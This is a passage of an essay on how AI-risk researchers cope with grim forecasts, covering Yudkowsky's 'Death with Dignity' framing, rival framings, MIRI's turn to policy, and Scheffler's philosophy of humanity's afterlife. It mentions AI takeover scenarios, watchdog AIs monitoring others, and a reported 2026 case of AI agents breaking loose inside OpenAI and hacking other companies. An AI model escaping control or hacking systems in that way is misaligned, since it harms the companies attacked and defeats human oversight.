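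All of this depends on whether the 10 percent is an honest estimate. Yudkowsky thinks people greatly overestimate such chances, and wrote that if an idea in a complicated, untested field seems to have a 40 percent chance of working, its real chance is zero. That is surely too strong as a general rule, but Arnold's puzzle players, who gave about 70 percent to nine assumptions that all turned out false, show how large the error can be. The 10 percent is fairly safe to rely on if the researcher settled on it before having a favorite project and would still plan the same way at 2 percent. If the researcher arrived at it because it was the figure required to justify a favorite project, it is the kind of overestimate Yudkowsky described.

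The hopeful case should also be broad, such as "my grim model is wrong somewhere" rather than "my grim model is wrong in exactly the way my scheme requires." The broad version covers far more possible surprises, and work such as training careful researchers or building trust between companies would help in many of them. Whichever version the researcher uses, they should plan for it without believing in it. They should still say 5 percent when asked, and lower the 10 percent if the evidence turns against it.

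Different people can also prepare for different surprises. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 post about decisions in situations where people can't list the possible consequences, recommends judging each action as part of a portfolio, and by its effect on several intermediate things rather than on one final outcome. A field with a thousand researchers can have some of them working on the assumption that alignment is easier than it looks, but it would be in trouble if all of them did.

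## Choosing a framing that does not dishearten: the objections and rival proposals of 2022 and 2023

Yudkowsky offered dignity as a goal that would keep people working when survival looked out of reach, but some of his readers thought it would do the opposite. A commenter called AI_WAIFU replied "Fuck. That. Noise." and wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up. AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future, and did not want to survive and then look back on having settled for less. AI_WAIFU thought the post would probably lead to "ineffective doomerism", and ended the comment by resolving to think carefully, make a plan and get to work.

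AI_WAIFU objected to the goal, and someone who shared Yudkowsky's forecast could do the same. Other complaints are harder to interpret because the post delivered "prognosis and prescription" together, as Bloom puts it in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025). One reader said the post had brought them to tears, and guessed that 10 to 40 percent of AI researchers suffer badly from dealing with such ideas every day. But this reader was distressed by the idea that humanity is doomed, and a more cheerful name for the goal would not have changed that. Another complaint was also more about the forecast than about dignity. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote the best-known alternative to the dignity framing, told commenters that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky constantly talked about how every plan would fail.

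Other readers found the post energizing, including the one who decided to start working on alignment. Another wrote that the prospect of family and friends dying soon was a strong motive, and wondered whether looking for ways to prevent a catastrophe might be more worthwhile than a high-paid job. The reader who was relieved not to have to believe in success compared it to "noticing your feet on the ground" and found it easier to be creative from that position.

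These readers, too, chose to comment, and someone too discouraged to work may be too discouraged to post. But the worry is reasonable. A climate activist in the same discussion reported that members getting too depressed to act had become one of the main threats to their movement, which now runs training sessions to prevent it.

### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, published the same month, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximize the log-odds of survival. He objected to the mindset because the phrase "die with dignity" still made him think of a patient who has stopped fighting.

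His replacement came from *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which players draw from decks they have built. A good player who is far behind looks for an out, a possible draw that could still win the game, and plays the current turn to be ready for it. Trying to limit the damage is tempting, but it usually means losing more slowly. Justis Mills, a *Magic* player who reviewed Bloom's essay, gave the example of relying on a 10 percent event followed by an independent 30 percent chance. That works only 3 percent of the time, but it is the right play if every safer-looking move is certain to lose.

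Ladish called his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's and said the difference was in the connotations. But Ladish sets his heart on survival, which Yudkowsky advises against, and says that imagining a glorious future helps him get up in the morning. He thinks a person can do this without changing their forecast, just as a *Magic* player can know that most of the ways the game could go end in a loss and still try to win until it is over.

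A commenter named Joe Collman pointed out a weakness in the comparison. *Magic* players can often work out what their outs are, but people trying to survive AI can't. They may be wrong that something is an out, and the outs they know about may be a small share of the total. By playing to those, they may ruin others they never noticed. Suppose the one route to survival that a team can see has a 1 percent chance, and all the routes it can't see have a combined 4 percent chance. A plan that doubles the first figure and halves the second would look very successful to the team, but it would lower humanity's overall chance from 5 percent to 4. Collman suggested that anyone who adopts the framing should first imagine someone screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" at them until it sinks in.

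Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find, and had already written that playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking, perhaps for new approaches to alignment, unusually talented researchers, or policies that would buy time. He told commenters that he knew of no outs. He worked on things that outs might require, and hoped someone would come up with a good one. In practice this is very close to Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a miracle without knowing what it will be.

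Another commenter thought dignity was more useful when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, because asking which plan makes death less likely then gives no answer. People may still be able to tell that one plan is a more serious and sensible effort than another. The commenter compared this to tidying a program's code when you don't know where the bugs are. This approach works only if a person's sense of dignity follows the odds of survival, and the commenter warned against taking dignity to mean avoiding a fuss or not looking strange.

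### Searching for plans that win

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought that aiming at dignity would make people worse at planning. He too accepted the grim forecast for the sake of argument. He asked readers to imagine their mother starving inside a vault with a professionally secured door. The reader doesn't know how to break in, and the mother will probably die before anyone opens it. Someone advises the reader not to get their hopes up, and to search for dignified plans that would work if the installers had made a mistake. Turner would search for plans that get her out. He thought a person could do that while remembering how unlikely it is to succeed, and that it is also the better way to find dignified plans.

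His reason comes from an older essay by Yudkowsky about "trying to try". People who want a door open know they haven't finished until it opens, but those who want to make the best use of their resources can settle for the first plan they think of. They can then invent a worse plan to prove that the first is best, and treat whatever effort they felt like making as all they had. Yudkowsky's example was someone who wants a million dollars, has one dollar left after lunch, and buys a lottery ticket.

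Bloom replied that Turner's claim is true only "if you're bad at making dignified plans". Yudkowsky defines the most dignified plan as the one that most improves the odds, so a person who stops at the first idea has planned badly by that standard too. Bloom had also been in a situation a little like the one with the vault, when Bloom's wife had cancer. Bloom did many things so that, if she died, Bloom would not look back and think of something that might have helped. She was well five years later. Bloom is still not sure whether that motive was closer to Yudkowsky's dignity or to Turner's determination to win.

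Bloom is right about the definition, but Turner's claim is about how people behave when they adopt it, and nobody has tested that. Arnold's puzzle players are weak evidence against Turner, because searching for winning plans led them to assume whatever their plans needed. Such a search may also miss work that helps without being a whole plan. For example, finding out who made the lock would not open the vault, but it would save time if a locksmith turned up.

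Turner himself recommended a lot of work of this kind. He wanted people to list the possible miracles by probability, work out what it would take to exploit each one, and train researchers with a matching range of skills, even before anyone saw a promising direction. In practice, he differed from Yudkowsky on what to tell newcomers. By Turner's account, Yudkowsky had little advice for them, probably because he was unsure what would help. Turner would have told them that the situation was bleak and they were individually unlikely to save the world, then sent those who were still interested to learn deep learning and join a training program.

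### Surviving without a dignified effort

Yudkowsky, Ladish and Turner discussed how to approach an effort that will probably fail. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disputed that premise in 2023 under the slogan "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 percent even if the communities working on existential risk stopped growing in size and influence and produced no very surprising insights.

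In his hopeful scenario, companies first build safe AI systems that are roughly as capable as people. He thought this might turn out to be easy or extremely hard. Companies have commercial reasons to search their systems for bad behavior, including the fear of lawsuits, and they could train some AIs as watchdogs that argue other AIs are dangerous. Safe systems might then greatly outnumber unsafe ones and do much of the remaining work. They could find a cheap alignment method that works for more powerful systems, fix security holes, or help persuade governments to act by demonstrating the danger.

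Karnofsky listed the main ways this could go wrong. AI might quickly pass human level before there are any safe human-level systems to help. Systems might not reach human level without also acquiring ambitious goals of their own. A few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered. He considered each of these less than 50 percent likely. But three independent obstacles with a 40 percent chance each would leave only a 22 percent chance of avoiding them all, though that is far above the chances of success for which Yudkowsky designed his framing.

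He also wrote that most successful human ventures, including the eradication of smallpox, look like "dumpster fires" from up close. A person sleeping under a bednet with gaping holes may still not get malaria. The smallpox comparison helps only if mistakes with AI can also be corrected. Health workers who missed an outbreak could return and contain it, but Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure with a superintelligence to be the last.

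Later events give both men some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares and Duncan Sabien in September 2026, recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI that May and were hacking other companies by July. This counts against the hope that ordinary training would make such systems safe. It is also the kind of mess Karnofsky expected and thought people might survive.

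If Karnofsky is right, humanity is already on the steeper part of the success curve, and many ordinary kinds of work improve its chances. He mentioned technical standards, computer security, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that the opposite view, that only a miracle or a few brilliant people can help, was partly self-serving, because it gives people who prefer research an excuse to avoid unpleasant public relations work. That suspicion fits MIRI less well now that MIRI puts so much of its effort into warning the public.

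### How the framings compare

A framing has to keep people working, but it should also leave their beliefs accurate and not make desperate acts more tempting. Nobody in the debate measured whether any framing did these things, and experiments on motivation in other settings are only indirect evidence.

People mostly reported what motivated them personally. Ladish was very confident that the dignity framing was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that playing to outs would help people like him, and not very confident that it was better in general. Bloom finds that the dignity framing basically works, and doubts that many people can stay motivated by something they give very low odds. Those who seem to manage it may have changed their goal to playing their outs as well as possible, which Bloom regards as equivalent to dignity points. Karnofsky's estimate might cheer up a pessimist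 who found it convincing, though he said that not feeling doomed, while nice, made little difference to him.

The best framing may also depend on when a person uses it. One of Ladish's commenters had gone through a period of mourning in October 2017 and thought it had been important, but did not want to feel that way hour by hour while working. This commenter expected many people to work better if they first absorbed the dignity post and then thought about outs from day to day. Another preferred the dignity framing because survival may depend on someone seizing a last-minute opportunity, and people who have already faced the prospect of death would be less likely to panic then.

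The framings differ in how much they risk distorting a person's beliefs. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* distinguishes three things a discouraged person can change: their psychology, their beliefs or their goals. It describes changing psychology as ideal but very hard, and changing beliefs as riskier than changing goals. Yudkowsky changes the goal, while Ladish and Turner try to change only the feelings. Karnofsky's proposal concerns beliefs, so a person should accept or reject it on the evidence about AI, however welcome it would be.

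Ladish saw that his framing might encourage people to assume they live in an easier world than they do. He answered that any successful plan will probably need several unlikely things to go right, and that people can legitimately work on one of them even if the others probably won't happen. Bloom still thought that outs would lead people into fantasy more easily than dignity would. A card player needs a complete route to victory, and Bloom suspected that people thinking about outs would look for one too. In his view, many good plans amount only to "we're better off if" someone understands AI systems or has at least talked to governments.

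The sharpest disagreement was about desperate acts. A *Magic* player cares only about winning, so the best out is worth playing however small its chance of success. One commenter pointed out that in life, a drastic action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2 percent but not if it improved them by 0.02 percent, and that the card-game framing discourages people from asking how large the improvement would be. Collman added that it is much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by a few readers who drew the wrong conclusion could outweigh the good done by many who drew the right one.

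Ladish replied that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and that people drawn to them tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, offers little comfort, because its members still killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He was more convincing when he said that, in 2022, too few people were trying to make good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He also found it frustrating to have to add warnings against such plans, as if nobody could advise people to stand up to bullies without telling them not to commit murder.

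The dignity framing did not prevent wild ideas either. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's own post asked about risky last-ditch strategies and wrote that "a cornered rat should always fight". One suggestion in that exchange was to put an electrode in a researcher's pleasure centers and give a colleague the controls. Someone else would have accepted breaking ordinary moral rules to improve the odds by one in 100,000.

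Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, warned in *On saving one's world* (2022) against the urge to "flail", or do things that show others how much trouble one is in. He suggested that a person injured alone on a desert island is likely to think quickly about what to do, while the same person among friends is more likely to flail. Many proposals to abandon careful scholarship or ethical integrity looked to him like flailing, as if a sufficiently extreme reaction would bring some authority to the rescue, and he asked who that authority was supposed to be. He argued that a dire problem does not necessarily have a dire-looking solution, so if calm or even playful research is most likely to save the world, people should do that, however badly it matches their fear.

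This advice does not depend on any forecast, but it leaves open what to do if the extreme option really is the one that works. A commenter on Bensinger's essay argued that people who are about to lose anyway should sometimes try an action that looks bad on average but has a small chance of a very good result. A reply under the dignity post had already said that such an attempt must not destroy the remaining chances if it fails.

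The worry about violence has arisen in practice. In *You can't trust violence*, the writer describes calling AI companies to warn their security teams after a former leader of the protest group Stop AI indicated possible violent intentions against OpenAI and then disappeared. The writer also says that people worried about extinction have solidly opposed violence. But a reader of *Terrorism is bad actually* worried that someone who considered international cooperation hopeless and the danger imminent might turn to violence just to gain "a month or two of normalcy" for their family. Yudkowsky's argument that violence won't save the world would not deter such a person, because they would no longer be trying to save it.

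Hopelessness may therefore be more dangerous than any particular slogan. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* argues that people who believe they can control AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. This plausible guess favors framings that leave people hope of change by lawful means, but it doesn't justify overstating the odds.

Bensinger said he loved both the dignity post and AI_WAIFU's reply. Yudkowsky was trying to stop people from losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU was trying to stop them from losing motivation. Bensinger would not recommend the dignity framing to everyone, because minds differ, and he advised people to try several framings and keep whichever worked for them. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* suggests trying a framing for an hour or two. That is long enough to learn whether it is depressing, but not whether it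 will still get someone to work in six months. People are also poor judges of whether a framing has made their plans less realistic or more reckless, so they should ask a colleague who doesn't share the framing.

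## Checking whether the announcement was cover for giving up

Some readers suspected that MIRI's research had failed and that the dignity post was presenting a lack of plans as a strategy. Yudkowsky had titled the post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", but it contained almost nothing about MIRI's plans. It mostly argued that people who expect to lose should still try to improve the odds. One commenter saw it as an attempt to get people to accept a catastrophe as inevitable without panicking.

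The commenter also thought MIRI had left other researchers without guidance. Yudkowsky expected almost everyone else's approach to fail too, but he wasn't telling them to give up or telling them all to join MIRI. The commenter wrote that not knowing what he did want them to do had left some people feeling "hung out to dry".

The commenter also suspected that the April 1 date gave Yudkowsky "plausible deniability" for extreme claims he had not properly defended. MIRI did not publish his fuller case, *AGI Ruin*, until June, so before then readers had to work out how much of the post was serious.

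### Bensinger's clarification

Rob Bensinger, who led MIRI's communications, replied in the comments with an answer that he said Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had endorsed. By his account, the post contained two jokes. One was the title, because a way of motivating oneself isn't a strategy for an organization. In the other, an imaginary reader asks whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky half-pretends that it is. Bensinger took the rest to be Yudkowsky's honest view in his usual loose style, so that "0%" did not literally mean zero. He then went through what the title might lead people to believe about MIRI.

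| Possible conclusion about MIRI | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| A plurality of its research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, think humanity's chance of success is very low, and MIRI will act accordingly | True |
| Everyone on the research team thinks the chance is extremely low, say below 5 percent | False |
| Researchers have to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk from AI | "False, obviously" |
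| MIRI will stay pessimistic even if the situation improves | "False, obviously" |

The pessimism predated the announcement. Bensinger cited a 2014 *Financial Times* paraphrase of Soares giving only a 5 percent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares's estimate rose to at least 10 percent after a conference in Puerto Rico where important people in the field seemed cooperative and well informed. It fell again when the politics got worse and he decided those people understood less than he had thought.

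Bensinger also conceded part of the charge. He guessed that one reason Yudkowsky wrote the post was that he and Soares had become less sure which actions would help. They had also come to think that survival was more likely if people in the field talked more candidly. The commenter accepted that MIRI's strategy was changing rather than incoherent.

Bensinger's guidance was to try new approaches to alignment, find ways to understand how current AI systems work, explain the danger to other scientists, and build skilled teams that could exploit a surprise when one came. The advice was reasonable, but people had to read far down a comment thread to find it. Bensinger agreed that MIRI was overdue for a post about its strategy, but MIRI didn't publish one for nearly two years.

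### What the survey asked

Bensinger's evidence that not everyone at MIRI was extremely pessimistic came from his *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). In May of that year, he sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI and several other organizations, and 44 replied. Seventeen of the recipients worked at MIRI, and five respondents identified themselves as MIRI staff. Those five answered the second question with 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. The median answer among all respondents was 30 percent.

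The question was how likely the future was to have "drastically less" value than it could have had because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Two of the five respondents put the probability at 96 percent or more, and the other three put it at 70 percent or less. So the team did not all agree, but five people are too few to show what was typical at MIRI. Bensinger warned that the five might be unusually pessimistic or optimistic, though he doubted that the range of views had changed much in the year since.

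The answers also cover more than extinction. A future in which people survive but lose most of what they could have achieved counts as a loss, so someone who answered 70 percent might give humanity a better than 30 percent chance of surviving. But the question leaves out disasters in which an AI system does exactly what a malicious owner wants. Small differences in how people read the question also mattered. One respondent who gave 96 percent said the answer would be more like 85 if deaths caused by developers' sheer carelessness did not count as "unintended".

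### What MIRI did before and after the post

An employee's denial is weak evidence that an organization hasn't given up, so MIRI's actions are a better guide. In an update from the end of 2024, MIRI dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. Soares said publicly in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed" and that MIRI was looking for plans that might still work. Yudkowsky's announcement came more than a year later, too late to disguise this failure as a strategy. MIRI has not hidden the failure since. On its "About" page, it writes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and describes its change of course in 2020 as chasing "what scraps of hope remained".

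MIRI retreated substantially, and its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It supported some smaller research projects, published its debates with other researchers and helped set up a shared office for other groups working on AI risk. Its newsletter stopped in July 2022 and resumed with MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). An outsider in late 2022 could reasonably have thought MIRI was winding down.

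The success of ChatGPT then got far more people talking about the danger. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME*, and his article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. That November, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" and submitted a *Written statement* (2023) for it. Senator Chuck Schumer opened the event by asking everyone for their p(doom). Bourgon later wrote that at the start of the year MIRI would not have predicted this much interest.

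In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Bourgon put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might act. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If they were not ready for that, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought these efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked even less likely to work. He chose the program by how much it might improve the odds, as the dignity post recommends.

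Someone at MIRI added a dissenting note to the update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and should remain a large part of its work. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Another welcomed the new strategy as an improvement on a "deceptively dignified" resignation to death. The second reader later apologized for being nasty, but left the comment up so MIRI could see that more people had agreed with it than disagreed.

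### The book and the campaign for a halt

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. But they write that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built one yet and people can still prevent it.

This hope differs from the miracle Yudkowsky was waiting for in 2021 and 2022. The book's readers need governments to believe his grim view of alignment and act in time, rather than for that view to be wrong. Government action may be just as unlikely, but it gives campaigners something definite to work for. MIRI's governance team has worked out what that action might look like. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous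 advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. The appeal was MIRI's first in six years, and MIRI had no idea how many of the people who once paid for its alignment research would pay for a political campaign. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted, from a matching grant and about 350 donors, more than half of them new. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which helped roughly triple MIRI's reserves.

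MIRI set aside $3.2 million of its roughly $8 million budget for 2026 for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which is now mostly on governance. It still supports what it calls a small amount of technical alignment research.

MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes what the outreach involves. StopWatch is a news service with daily commentary that also covers jobs and privacy, in the hope of reaching people who don't yet worry about extinction. MIRI also published an article in *The Hill* calling on the US government to lead a global halt, produced six new governance papers, and asked supporters to contact their political representatives. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, MIRI responded with a post called "Meeting the moment". It also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

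### How much of the suspicion survives

MIRI largely stopped trying to solve alignment, so donors who had funded it for that purpose had reason to feel let down. In April 2022 it also had no good replacement for that work. But by 2024 it had a new plan and new staff, and donors who had funded it to help prevent extinction could see that it was still trying to do so.

MIRI's survival is weak evidence that it hadn't given up, because an organization with salaries to pay and millions in reserve may keep going whatever its staff privately believe. Its choice of work is better evidence. If MIRI had given up and only wanted to look busy, it could have kept publishing technical papers, which it already knew how to do. Instead, it took on political work in which it had little experience and could easily fail in public.

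In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader raised a more difficult complaint, asking which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee, speaking personally, named the book and some of the earlier mathematical research. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". MIRI tries many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and the employee believed its private estimates of those chances were fairly accurate, but gave no figures. If a group expects most of its projects to fail, donors learn little from another failure and can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgment. MIRI could help them by publishing its estimates before each project starts.

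Critics also doubt that MIRI would notice if its pessimism were wrong. In a review of the book for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complained that AI had changed from hand-coded programs to neural networks trained on human writing, while MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same. A MIRI employee answered that the argument never depended on how AI systems were built. MIRI did change its plans when the public was more receptive than it expected, and Bourgon wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year before.

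That reception was a small miracle in Yudkowsky's sense, because it came from a direction MIRI's leaders had not been working in, and they had money, a reputation and a well-known spokesman ready to take advantage of it. But the dignity framing may have had little to do with the change. Bourgon attributed it to the progress of AI, the slow pace of alignment research and the public's reaction, all of which could have persuaded someone who had never heard of the framing. Bensinger had also said that MIRI's researchers were free to ignore it.

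The campaign has not yet produced an international halt, and nobody knows how much, if at all, it has raised the odds of survival. MIRI's example shows that people can take a very grim view, talk about dying with dignity, and still work for years to prevent that outcome. But they had colleagues, a budget and donors who asked what the money had achieved. A researcher working alone has none of these and could more easily use the same words as an excuse to stop.

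## Judging whether the work keeps its point if no one survives

Measuring success in log-odds gives an alignment researcher something to achieve, but doesn't settle whether the achievement would matter if everyone died. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has examined how much of what people do depends on others living after them.

### What depends on other people living on

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to imagine that they would live a normal life span, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their deaths. He expected this knowledge to dismay most people and weaken their interest in much of what they do, even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He developed the lectures into a 2013 book, *Death and the Afterlife*.

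His main example is cancer research. He thought a project would be especially vulnerable if success might be a long way off, or if its value lay in helping many people over a long time, and cancer research fits both. Researchers already work cheerfully on cures they don't expect to live to see, but he thought they would be discouraged if everyone else were going to die too.

The asteroid would also kill people's children and friends, which alone might explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore added a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. No woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, but nobody will come after them. Like James, he found it plausible that apathy and despair would spread through such a world, and that even books, food and sex might lose some of their appeal. His argument depends only on a weaker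 claim, which he called the afterlife conjecture, that people in the infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and care less about them.

That is a guess about how people would react, and their reaction might be wrong. Scheffler imagined a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. Their work would feel important again, but he doubted that people offered the drug would expect it to make their work actually important. So people seem to think that the value of what they do depends on humanity really having a future. Scheffler allowed that they could be mistaken, though he found that hard to believe about cancer research and was less sure about scholarship.

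### The replies

Susan Wolf, one of four philosophers who replied to Scheffler in the book, was more interested in how people ought to react. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expected the news to disorient people at first, but saw no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it" and go back to creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other. She and Scheffler disagreed about Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. Scheffler thought Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death, but Wolf thought he would still have plenty of time to benefit from his homework.

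Harry Frankfurt argued that people value many things for their own sake. In a passage Altshuler quotes in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Frankfurt wrote that a painting or a novel could be enormously satisfying to its maker even if nobody would be around to admire it after doomsday. Altshuler replies that a person can believe philosophy is valuable and still see no point in producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death, and doubts that Frankfurt would bother to write a reply to Scheffler there. But Frankfurt would have no readers on the island even while he was alive, whereas an alignment researcher has colleagues who can read and use a result this year.

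Timmerman offers a better test in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. While carving, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value the sculpture less, because the same guests will enjoy it as much as she expected. He concludes that most people could make up for the projects they lost by taking on others that help the living, though it would still be appropriate to lament that no generations would come after them.

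Niko Kolodny's reply was mostly about Scheffler's views on death. According to an anonymous reader's notes, *Kolodny, Niko - That I should Die and Others Live* (2014), he questioned how people can reasonably fear ceasing to exist if, as Scheffler also believed, living forever would rob their lives of value. Kolodny had earlier suggested a choice that Scheffler put in a footnote to the lectures. A person can die sooner and have humanity survive long afterward, or live to old age and have humanity perish at the moment they die. Neither option leaves anyone alone, so someone who chooses the earlier death must have some other reason for wanting humanity to go on.

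Reviewing Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston considered the claim that human lives can be worthwhile only if worthwhile lives come after them. Humanity will end eventually, so if the claim were true, the last generation's lives would not be worthwhile, and neither would their parents' lives, and so on back to the beginning. Johnston compared this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return depends on finding more investors. He wasn't sure that Scheffler accepted so strong a claim, but doubted that anyone could stop comfortably at a weaker one. Johnston himself held that music, friendship and help for people in distress are already good, whatever happens later.

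Scheffler said that people don't need humanity to be immortal, only to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their deaths. He admitted he couldn't quite explain why, and guessed that people don't know how to think about billions of years. That may describe them accurately, but it gives them no reason to think their lives would become worthless if the end were close. The replies to Scheffler refute that conclusion. They do much less to show that cancer research would keep its point, because its main purpose requires future patients.

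### Why work on survival is a special case

Unlike the cancer researcher in Scheffler's example, who can't do anything about the asteroid, an alignment researcher is trying to prevent the catastrophe. Scheffler treated humanity's survival as an exception to his conjecture, because survival would still matter to people who knew it wasn't going to happen. He also called it a stroke of good fortune that people can do something to help humanity survive, such as working on climate change or nuclear proliferation, when they can do nothing to survive their own deaths.

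A grim forecast therefore affects the two researchers differently. If humanity will probably die out soon, there is less reason to look for a cure that will take fifty years, but there may be more reason to work on preventing the extinction. Scheffler stipulated that nothing could be done in either of his scenarios, so neither describes a researcher who puts the chance of survival at 5 percent. If the chance really were zero, though, the alignment researcher could be worse off, because a cure might still help some patients before the end, while a method for aligning superintelligence would help no one if it were never used.

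The infertility scenario also leaves out early death, which is a large part of what people fear from AI. An AI catastrophe would kill billions of people alive now. Alignment research is partly for their benefit, so a researcher who cared nothing about future generations would still have a strong reason to do it. The work may also do good before any catastrophe. If a test for deception catches a medical chatbot misleading its users, it has helped those users even if a later system kills them.

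None of this will satisfy someone who mainly wanted to leave something behind. Trisel (2004) quotes the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who thought people have a basic need to further causes, places and institutions that they hope will flourish after their deaths. Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, commented on Yudkowsky's 2025 essay about staying sane that people whose sense of meaning depends on the world persisting, and on making a mark on it, won't know what to do with their lives if there will be nothing left to mark. Such people might behave calmly and still have no idea what a sane response would be.

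The reply to Sotala was "Base plan: Stay still, die quietly." It was meant as a minimum, better than going crazy, that anyone could replace if they thought of something better. But Sotala had asked what that better thing might be. Johnston's and Wolf's examples are a more useful answer, because teaching someone or caring for a sick friend doesn't need a lasting effect to be worthwhile. None of these philosophers offers evidence that a person who has spent twenty years hoping to have a lasting effect can come to feel this.

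### Lewis and the atomic bomb

In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, C. S. Lewis (1948) gave a similar answer to people frightened of nuclear war. He reminded them that they were always going to die, many of them unpleasantly, and that their ancestors had lived with plague and Viking raids. If the bomb came, he wanted people to be "doing sensible and human things" such as working, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, not huddling together thinking about bombs.

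He knew his readers would answer that they were worried about the end of civilization, not just their own deaths. He replied that civilization would end anyway, because the stars will burn out. He compared nature to a sinking ship. The passengers would certainly care if they heard the boiler might blow up now, but those who already knew the ship was sinking would be less frantic than those who thought it would reach a destination.

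Many people worried about AI like Lewis's passage about darts, including some who reject the rest of the essay. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Bloom objects that Lewis treats the bomb as something that either comes or doesn't, whatever anyone does. Bloom leaves open whether that was true of the bomb, but thinks it is false of AI, since even ordinary people in Western democracies can lobby governments, companies and their neighbors. Bloom thinks such people should spend a lot of their time thinking about AI, though not all of it. Lewis lists working among the sensible things to do, so a researcher can follow his advice by doing their job, but the advice is less useful to someone deciding whether to give up a free evening to write to a senator.

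His argument about the stars is weaker. A LessWrong reader objected that it matters a great deal if humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would. Bloom made the same point about individuals, for whom every year of life is precious. Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002) defends a more careful version of Lewis's claim. Lenman argues that it makes no difference from an abstract, impersonal point of view when humanity disappears, but accepts that people have good local and personal reasons to want it to happen later.

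Lewis did not think that sensible activities were enough. He saw three options if nature is all there is: suicide, pleasure, or defying the universe by living according to human values, which is close to the response Camus defended. He admired defiance but thought it failed, because a meaningless universe would have produced those values too. He concluded that human beings must come from somewhere beyond nature. Someone who doesn't share his religion can reject the premise that the worth of our values depends on their origin. Johnston's examples don't depend on where human values came from, and a child enjoys a warm bath regardless of what eventually happens to the stars.

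### What a delay is worth

Some of the value of safety work depends on final success. A correct theory of how to align a superintelligence is worth very little to a civilization that dies before using it. But delaying a catastrophe has value even if humanity doesn't survive in the end, because people live through the extra time.

Suppose a catastrophe is certain to kill everyone on a particular day, and a new law postpones it by one month. About 8 billion people would each live a twelfth of a year longer, for a total of about 670 million life-years. If someone saved from an early death lives another 40 years on average, that is equivalent to saving about 17 million people. Even a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a delay would add about 670 life-years on average.

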